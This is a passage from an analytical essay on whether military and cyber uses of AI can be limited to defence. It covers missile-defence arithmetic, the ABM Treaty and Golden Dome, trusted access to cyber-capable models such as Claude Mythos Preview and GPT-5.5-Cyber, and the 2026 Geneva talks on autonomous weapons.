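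The figure of 0.0064 assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but real failures often have a common cause. Suppose B has a decoy with a 20% chance of fooling all of A's interceptors and an 80% chance of fooling none. Each interceptor still has a 0.8 chance of success, and about 120 warheads still arrive on average if B attacks first. But if A strikes first, there is now a 20% chance that all 20 of B's remaining warheads arrive, which raises the expected number to four. Few leaders would accept that risk. Still, B cannot count on A's caution, because B doesn't know how well A's software distinguishes decoys from warheads, and A may trust its own tests too much.

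B can restore its deterrent by building more warheads. To land 20 warheads after losing 90% of its force, B would need 100 to survive, which requires an arsenal of 1,000. A hundred purely defensive interceptors would therefore have led B to build 800 more warheads.

### The treaty that limited defences

The United States and the Soviet Union followed this reasoning when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It forbade each country to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have one defensive site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they agreed to limit themselves to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space.

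The ABM Treaty allowed an interceptor site around missile silos because interceptors there help the missiles survive a first strike, which makes retaliation more certain. Interceptors around many cities would instead protect a population from retaliation. Jervis described this as a reversal of common sense, in which offensive weapons provide defence. A defensive-only rule would most clearly permit the kind of system that the treaty restricted.

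The historical record only partly supports the theory. Both sides kept adding warheads after 1972, so limits on defence did not end the arms race. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea, and the American and Russian arsenals continued to shrink for years afterwards, perhaps partly because the American system stayed small, with 44 interceptors. But Russia also developed weapons to get past such defences, and in 2018 President Putin presented several of them as a response to the American withdrawal.

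### Golden Dome

The dispute resumed in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those by major powers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a more modest first stage. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said on 17 September that this stage would connect existing systems by 2028 and guard against an attack by a "rogue nation" and against decapitation, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and other new technology.

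A defence against strikes on a country's leaders worries rivals less than a shield over its cities, because leaders who survive can order retaliation. But Russia and China cannot be sure the programme will stop there, since Trump's order covers their missiles too. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* notes that the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, has asked how the two countries might respond.

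Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its plans. Trump has asked Congress for another $18 billion for the coming year, but Senate Majority Leader John Thune has indicated that the money is unlikely to come. Guetlein warns in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) that the effort would probably end without additional funding.

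The second premise looks weak here by Jervis's test of cost. Guetlein himself told senators in April that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long run, El Cronista reports. He hopes later technology will be cheaper. The most ambitious part of the plan, a network of interceptors in orbit, could need thousands of them, according to Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. So many are needed partly because satellites keep moving, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment.

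War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that missiles are hard to intercept at every stage of flight. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for less than three minutes, so an interceptor in orbit has very little time to reach it. The missile then releases its warheads and decoys, which travel together through space for 30 to 45 minutes, and no American system has been shown to tell them apart in realistic conditions. The final descent lasts about 30 seconds, and a defence at that stage can protect only a small area.

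The article also calls the space interceptors destabilising, which is compatible with calling them ineffective. A shield that fails against 200 warheads may still threaten a state that expects to have only 20 left, and rival governments have to plan for how well the shield might work in 2035.

AI's role in the programme is easier to infer than to document. Software would have to pick out warheads among decoys, assign interceptors to them and begin some attacks within seconds. The Insider, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and two other firms from a contest to write software for controlling the interceptor satellites, but it does not describe that software as AI. Progress in recognising decoys would matter most for stability, because it would remove the common cause of failure in the example and bring A's prospects after a first strike closer to 0.0064.

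### Finding submarines

The shield in the example is so effective because A's first strike has already destroyed 90% of B's warheads. Nuclear powers guard against such a strike by putting missiles on submarines. Suppose B keeps half of its 200 warheads at sea, where A cannot find them. A's strike then destroys 90 of the 100 on land and leaves B with 110. A's interceptors stop about 80 of those, and the 30 or so that get through should be enough to deter A.

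AI could weaken this protection. A submarine makes some noise and slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Machine learning is good at finding weak patterns in large amounts of noisy data, so a navy might use it to combine readings from underwater microphones, drones and aircraft and track submarines that no single sensor could. Similar software could search satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles. If A could find and sink enough of B's submarines before they fired, B would be back to about 20 warheads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn more generally that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of a great-power war.

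Tracking all of B's submarines at once is very hard, though. If B has four submarines at sea and A has a 0.9 probability of following each one, independently of the others, the chance of following all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Missing one could be disastrous for A, since a single Russian submarine can launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks. There is no public evidence that any navy can track a major rival's whole submarine fleet, and quieter boats and decoys can offset better detection. Still, a government that fears for its submarines may put its other missiles on higher alert long before anyone can prove the fear is justified.

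A defensive-only rule would do little about this, because a sensor network does not attack anything. Navies also want one for defense, to find submarines that might sink merchant ships. In 1978, Jervis suggested that a state with no wish to attack could give up research on hunting submarines, but he saw that it might need the same research to learn whether its own submarines were safe.

### Small shields and shared shields

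Supporters of missile defence can reply that a small shield would stop an accidental launch or a North Korean attack while leaving Russia and China able to retaliate. But even a limited attack can be fairly large. War on the Rocks estimates that one missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads and that a limited strike meant to coerce the United States could involve 60. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each.

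A shield that could handle such attacks could also stop the 20 warheads that B has left after A's first strike. Some proposals for limited defence even include protection against a "ragged retaliation", meaning whatever an enemy can still launch after losing much of its force. A small shield should therefore worry China, which has several hundred warheads, more than Russia, which has thousands. A cap on the number of interceptors would reassure both countries, but it would not limit software that made each interceptor more accurate.

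Another reply is that both sides could have shields, as President Reagan proposed when he offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. If B in the example also has 100 interceptors, and A attacks B's 200 single-warhead missiles with 200 warheads, the outcome depends on what B's interceptors guard. Each warhead that arrives has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target. If the interceptors guard B's missiles, they stop about 80 of A's warheads. The other 120 destroy about 108 missiles, leaving B with 92. About 17 of those get past A's shield, so B keeps a deterrent. If the interceptors guard B's cities instead, only 20 of its missiles survive, and A can stop almost all of them.

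Drexler's plan would also limit attacking forces. If each state had 20 warheads and 100 interceptors, neither could expect to land a single warhead on the other, and they would be in Jervis's fourth world. But each state would be strongly tempted to cheat. A state that secretly kept another 180 warheads could land about 120 in a surprise attack, and its victim would have almost no way to retaliate. Both sides would also have to build their shields at the same pace, because the slower one would be in B's original position until it caught up. Drexler concedes that if one power became confident of a decisive lead in AI, an adversary might see grounds for a pre-emptive strike.

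### Wars without nuclear weapons

The nuclear objection does not apply to states that don't depend on nuclear retaliation. If such a state's neighbour learns to shoot down drones or stop columns of tanks, the state loses some of its ability to invade but no deterrent it needs to survive. The second and third premises are also more plausible for these states. If AI made a guarded border very hard to cross, a state could spend less on forces able to attack and would alarm its neighbours less.

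However, experts have found it hard to tell when defence has the advantage. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, cheap missiles destroyed many tanks and aircraft, and the first analyses concluded that defence had regained the advantage. Buying missiles at $20,000 each seemed more sensible than buying tanks at half a million. By 1978, closer study had cast doubt on this conclusion, and Jervis thought no firm judgement was possible. AI-guided drones raise the same difficulty, because they can destroy an invader's tanks cheaply but can also attack cities. Defences against conventional missiles are not dependable either. War on the Rocks notes that in the recent war in the Middle East, even firing several advanced interceptors at each medium-range missile did not guarantee a hit.

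A peaceful state may also need offensive forces to drive out an invader, to pressure an enemy into accepting peace, or to keep a promise to help a distant ally. The United States could not keep such a promise with forces that only guarded its own coast.

A rule for conventional war would also be hard to keep separate from nuclear forces. Nine states, including the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, and the same radars, satellites and submarine sensors can be used in both conventional and nuclear war. The rule is therefore most promising between neighbours without nuclear weapons, and for systems that cannot advance with an army, such as border sensors and fixed interceptors.

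## Reserving cyber-capable models for defenders

Cybersecurity already has something close to a defensive-only rule, though companies apply it and no treaty requires it. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI withheld from the public some of their models that are best at breaking into computers, and offered them to people who protect networks. Under this approach, called trusted access, a developer gives a capability only to vetted users, usually defenders. The hope is that defenders can repair much of the world's software before attackers get comparable tools.

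### Why the restriction falls on people

An attacker and a defender can both start by finding the same vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse it. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake, while the defender writes a patch, which is a change that removes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked real. wolfSSL now has a patch.

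Defenders need models that can write exploits as well as find and patch flaws. Automated searches produce false alarms, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Running the exploit again after the repair shows whether the patch worked. Organisations also hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, which requires most of the skills of a real attacker.

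The design test fails for cyber-capable models, so developers judge a customer's purpose from who the customer is. They also apply a version of the location test by allowing customers to attack only systems they own or have permission to test. It is usually easier to establish who owns a server than where a disputed border runs. But a request often doesn't show whether the user has permission, so the developer has to vet the user as well as filter the request.

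### Differential access

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named this idea "differential access" and gave it a framework. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* defines the term as shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The paper sets out three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

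| Approach | Risk of the capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium | Vetted users, with more freedom for those the developer trusts more |
| Deny by default | Highest, such as a tool that gives a criminal group the skills of a state | A few selected defenders |

Managed access could have several tiers. In the framework's example, makers of operating systems and major security products get the full model with few safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use the model to write an exploit that proves a flaw exists, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version, which blocks work that an attacker could use.

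To choose an approach, a developer first scores the model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). The overall score is the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one task and 5 at another gets a 5. The developer then considers how much damage an attack on each defender would do, and whether that defender can use the model securely.

Reserving models for defenders favours large technology companies, for good reason, since one repair to a popular operating system protects everyone who installs it. But hospitals, schools and water utilities, which are attractive targets with little money for security, get access late. The framework also warns of an "offensive overhang", in which a developer restricts a model so tightly that defenders are unprepared when somebody steals it or builds a similar one.

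### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's scheme is close to denial by default. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, points out that Mythos is a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool. Anthropic withheld the whole model because it was too good at hacking.

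The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). There were about 50 in all. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

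By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for serious flaws in those projects show how much work remains after a model reports a flaw.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
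| Proved real | 1,587 |
| Proved both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the projects | 530 |
| The projects had patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on without checking, at the projects' request. The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the model look impressive, but the small number at the bottom is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

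Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches because most of its reports were recent, and it thought it had missed some patches released without an announcement. It also conceded that the people who maintain this software, often volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

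Organisations that fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sells openly. Having staff who can make the repairs seems to matter at least as much as having a stronger model.

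### OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI gives more people access to its cyber-capable models than Anthropic does, and relies more on filtering their requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the models respond at each level to requests about a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites.

| Level | Who gets it | Write an exploit for the flaw | Run it against a live address |
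|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Refuses, offers safer checks | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Writes it, with a practice server | Refuses |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group under closer controls | Not shown | Prepares the attack and tries it on a practice server |

The live request in this demonstration includes no proof that the user has permission to attack the address, so safety at the most permissive level depends heavily on OpenAI vetting the right people and monitoring what they do. Users with ordinary trusted access still cannot get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

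The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than the public model, not more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that a new version in June scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The model reserved for defenders had therefore also become more capable of attack than the public one.

Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders, lets security firms use the models on behalf of customers who never get access themselves. A hospital could therefore benefit from a powerful model without running it or protecting it from theft. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) divides access into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for penetration testing and similar jobs.

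OpenAI has also tried to avoid flooding volunteers with reports. In its *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers check findings before open-source maintainers see them. The programme's web page, *Daybreak*, reports 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, though some findings may be false alarms or duplicates. The count does not separate serious flaws from minor ones, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's.

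Some of the people behind the IAPS framework complained in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The offer addresses part of the complaint, but a small water utility may still have nobody to install the patches.

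### Who could test the model in April

Governments also needed access to learn how dangerous the model was. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. An intruder may also have to move from one computer to the next and take control of something valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches advanced AI, tests whether models can carry out all these steps using two cyber ranges, which simulate long attacks. By late May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

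In its first assessment of the model, published in April, the institute found a significant leap over earlier models but could not say for certain whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The tests therefore show that the model can link the steps of an attack together, which is alarming in itself, but not that it could defeat a competent security team.

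Other European governments could not run such tests. Citing interviews by Politico, The Decoder reports that of eight national cybersecurity agencies, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office was in regular dialogue with the company, but the Commission would not say whether it had access to the model.

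Britain's advantage came partly from preparation. Its institute had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to recruit specialists. European law also helped less than it might have. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU's AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the European market. Withholding a model for safety may therefore also keep it from the regulators who would examine it, although EU guidelines count some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

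Access widened over the next two months. By late June, OpenAI had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU bodies including ENISA. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU, but describes most of the world as excluded. Even those admitted could not rely on keeping access. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* recounts that Anthropic paused its rollout after a US order barred foreign nationals from using its models.

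### When more searching helps the attacker

Suppose instead that everyone had the same model. Attackers and defenders would both find more flaws, and it is not obvious who would gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of this problem. They count zero days, meaning vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is:

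A × (N − D) / N

The defender has missed a fraction (N − D) / N of the flaws. If the two sides search independently, the defender will, on average, have missed the same fraction of the flaws that the attacker finds.

If a system has 100 flaws, each side might independently find any one of them with probability q. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker finds 100q flaws on average, of which a share 1 − q are unrepaired, leaving 100q(1 − q) that it can exploit.

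| Chance of finding each flaw, for both sides | Attacker finds | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |

When attackers and defenders both search poorly for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once both search well, the defender has found nearly every flaw the attacker could use, so better tools help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find a similar pattern in land war, where small armies leave gaps along a border but large ones can cover it.

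Trusted access is meant to avoid the dangerous middle of this table. If defenders reach 0.9 while attackers stay at 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws, of which only one is still open. If those values are reversed, 81 of the flaws attackers find are still open.

The pattern does not extend to every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors would keep helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of success, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors lead to two hits on average, and 100 against 100 lead to 20. Unlike a patch, which closes a flaw for good, an interceptor stops at most one missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms could favour either attackers or defenders. Evidence that AI favours defenders in cybersecurity would therefore be a poor guide to whether it favours them in other military uses.

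Even for software, the model relies on the strong assumptions that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for defenders who use the same AI model as their attackers, because both sides would tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, they would find exactly the same flaws, and the attacker would have none left to exploit if the defender repaired them first.

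### When repairs fall behind

However, the formula counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects were still open in May. If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the share still open is 1 − 0.5q, and the attacker is left with 100q(1 − 0.5q) flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw, for both sides | Open if the defender repairs all it finds | Open if it repairs half |
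|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

The figures in the right-hand column never fall, so better tools keep helping the attacker, however good they get. The total eventually falls only if the repair rate is above half. At a rate of three-quarters, for example, it peaks at about 33 and falls to 25 when both sides find everything.

At the 14% repair rate in Anthropic's early figures, about 79 flaws would remain open when both sides search at 0.9, nearly as many as the 81 left when the defender searches at 0.1 and repairs everything it finds. The true rate should be higher by now, and defenders may repair the worst flaws first. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and its release can show attackers where to look in computers that have not been updated.

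The R Street Institute argues that defenders still have to find and patch vulnerabilities, and that there are better strategies than tiered access. The arithmetic supports its emphasis on patching but doesn't show that tiers are pointless, because an attacker held at 0.1 can find only 10 flaws even if nobody repairs anything.

Tiered access may not hold attackers back for long. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already has such capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Once attackers have comparable models, the benefit of tiered access will depend on how much defenders repaired in the meantime.

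### The position of excluded states

A state without access still gains something from Project Glasswing, because its ministries use many of the same browsers and operating systems and can install the same patches. Since May, Anthropic has also let partners publish the flaws they find, reversing its original confidentiality terms, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

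But the scheme's partners may not be checking the state's own tax system or the software that runs its power grid. Suppose that half of the state's 100 flaws are in widely used programs, where Glasswing partners find and repair 90%, and half are in local software, where the state's own staff find and repair 10%. An attacker with a strong model can find 45 of the original flaws in each half. Of those, about 4.5 remain open in the shared software and 40.5 in the local software, or 45 in total. If the state had the same model as the attacker, it could repair 90% of its local flaws too, which would reduce the total to nine.

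An excluded state also cannot be sure how governments with access will use the model. An agency that protects its own country's networks may share staff or tools with one that breaks into foreign networks. A developer can forbid such attacks and monitor its customers, but an outsider cannot check what it permits. A rival's access to the best model for finding security flaws may look much like preparation for an attack, so a scheme meant for defence can still produce a security dilemma.

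How much a state loses by being excluded depends on whether its attackers have the model and on how well the state can repair flaws. In the table below, anyone with the model finds each flaw with probability 0.9, anyone without it finds each flaw with probability 0.1, and the state gets no help from partners.

| Who has the model | Open if the state repairs all it finds | Open if it repairs half |
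|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9 | 9.5 |
| Only the attacker | 81 | 85.5 |
| Both | 9 | 49.5 |

As long as attackers lack the model, giving it to everyone does not benefit an excluded state, and could leave that state much worse off if it is slow to patch. Once attackers have the model, exclusion becomes very harmful. Access would then let a state that repairs everything close 72 flaws, but one that repairs half would close only 36. An excluded state that expects attackers to catch up within a year therefore has good reason to ask now for both access and help with repairs.

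## What states have agreed and refused so far

Governments have not yet accepted any binding limit written specifically for military AI. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which could restrict their models without asking anyone, governments have to persuade each other. In their latest attempt, at a conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November, they agreed to spend two years developing an international "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Diplomats use that word for any agreed text, binding or not.

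### The Geneva conference

The conference was the five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and includes the ban on blinding lasers. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also called for negotiations, limited to one year, on a new protocol, an addition to the treaty with its own rules.

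CCW decisions need consensus, so any party can block them. The rule is stricter than it has to be, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to accept it. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. But if most states had joined, Russia could still have been criticized for using the weapons it covered, so it had a reason to block the negotiations.

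On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Under the consensus rule, this kept the conference from adopting an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. No other state backed the objection, according to a report by the German news agency DPA cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid hearing about its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Delegates did much of the week's work in closed, informal meetings and never reviewed how states apply the existing treaty.

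States still came fairly close to agreeing on negotiations. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by Head Topics, describes a late draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mostly have set out how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, with new rules added where appropriate. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

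The final text is weaker than that draft. A group of governmental experts is to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Yeni Şafak). The group can recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, Anews, 2026).

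The choice of verb probably matters less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a binding treaty, while the Geneva group has no such certainty. The Geneva group also works by consensus, so a state that opposed a binding text in 2026 can block it again in 2028.

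### Who objected

Russia led the opposition, and the United States also resisted binding rules. Before the conference, Washington proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, IBTimes UK reports, citing the American broadcaster NPR. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's report in Romanian.

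Press accounts conflict on the positions of some of the other military powers. NPR lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Guardian lists both among the developers of AI weapons that opposed a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Their statements at a preparatory meeting in September fit neither account well. According to an unofficial, automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France would accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to work with states that disagreed, and Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument", but neither insisted that the result be binding.

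China's position is less clear. In September it said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In October it abstained when the question of a new protocol came up in New York, but the Guardian reports that in November it expressed support for one, or at least openness to it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China loses little by being ambiguous as long as Russia and the United States are willing to refuse a protocol themselves.

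### The vote in New York

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Most press accounts describe this as a vote of the General Assembly, but according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted by Anews, it took place in the committee. Every UN member has a seat on the committee, so the count is a good guide to states' opinions, but the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts later in the year. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are not binding.

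In December 2024 the Assembly adopted an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The total in favour has hardly changed in two years, but the United States and Israel have joined the opposition. The request to states has become firmer over the same period. The UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 asked them only to finish a list of possible elements "with a view to future negotiations."

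Fewer governments would fight for a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. A state can vote for a resolution without giving anything up and then accept a weaker text in Geneva, where every objection uses up goodwill. NPR's count of at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable is probably a better measure of how many would fight.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, or that states find unacceptable on other grounds. They want it to allow the rest under conditions such as testing, human control and limits on targets.

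To do this, states first need to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the experts' group, describes one as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts later changed the draft but kept a definition, which the United States praised in September as something that had long eluded them.

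This definition leaves out most of the military AI now in use. A target-recommendation system doesn't engage targets itself, and a drone with last-mile autonomy attacks a target that its operator has chosen. Mother Jones cites a UN finding that drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and some of those drones were semi-autonomous. Even if every state complied, a treaty based on this definition might prevent few such casualties.

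The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It defines the weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. France thought the report confirmed the two-part approach, but Cuba complained that the report had dropped it. Both can be right, because the report still contains prohibitions but, according to Brazil, the experts diluted them.

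The experts gave up parts of the earlier draft. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed clauses in that draft that the ICRC considered essential. One prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Another required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil said in September that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and that it did not recognise the prohibition of weapons with uncontrollable effects. Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

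### The Red Cross's limits on targets

The ICRC, which works to protect victims of war and promotes the laws of war, wants two further rules on what an autonomous weapon may attack.

The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's clause covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile, the pattern its software looks for, represents a person. The ICRC's main reason is that soldiers are no longer lawful targets once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. It finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of hitting such a soldier. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would obtain them.

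The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, its location, how an army is using it, or how an army intends to use it. Tanks, warships and military radars are targets by nature, and will almost certainly still be military when the weapon arrives. The ICRC contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. Software that still classified the bus as a target after it returned to carrying passengers could kill civilians.

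At Zaporizhzhia in July, the Russian operators sent their drones to a petrol station, but one hit an apartment building. A petrol station might become a lawful target if an army fuels its vehicles there, but it isn't military by nature, so the second rule would have forbidden the attack even if the drone had hit the propane tanks.

Supporters of the first rule should acknowledge that it could make it harder for an invaded state to defend itself. A state short of soldiers may want machines to stop infantry as well as tanks, and an invader could respond to the rule by sending its troops forward on foot. The defender could still attack them with remotely piloted drones, but only where jamming had not cut the link.

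### How this differs from a defensive-only rule

The Red Cross's rules concern the target and human control, and they apply equally to the invader and the invaded. The table below compares them with the five tests of defensive use, which are based on a weapon's design, target, location, trigger and purpose. The weapons in the table act without a human decision.

| Weapon | The two ICRC rules | The five tests of defensive use |
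|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at an incoming missile | Allow | Design, target and trigger allow; location and purpose depend on the mission |
| 40 km loitering munition hunting tanks in a country its owner has invaded | Allow | All forbid |
| Sentry gun on a state's own border, returning fire at soldiers on foot | Forbid | All but the target test allow |

The results are nearly opposite for the last two weapons. The ICRC's rules would let an aggressor hunt its victim's tanks, if it met the other conditions on testing and human control, but would forbid the victim to guard its border with a gun that automatically shoots at soldiers.

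This follows from a basic principle of the law of war, which gives both sides the same duties regardless of who started the fighting. The principle is practical because a soldier can see whether a target is a tank or a person without knowing who started the war. Such rules could spare civilians and surrendering soldiers, but they do little to make war less likely, since they do not make an invasion harder or reassure a neighbour that none is coming. The defensive-only rule was meant to do that, and no proposal before the Geneva conference tried to. The 2015 open letter asked for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons, but diplomats have based their text on human control instead.

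### Why states want binding rules, or refuse them

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia made the fullest case against new rules. It argued that the law of war already covers weapons that use AI, that nobody has given a convincing reason for more prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepted that humans must keep control over these weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

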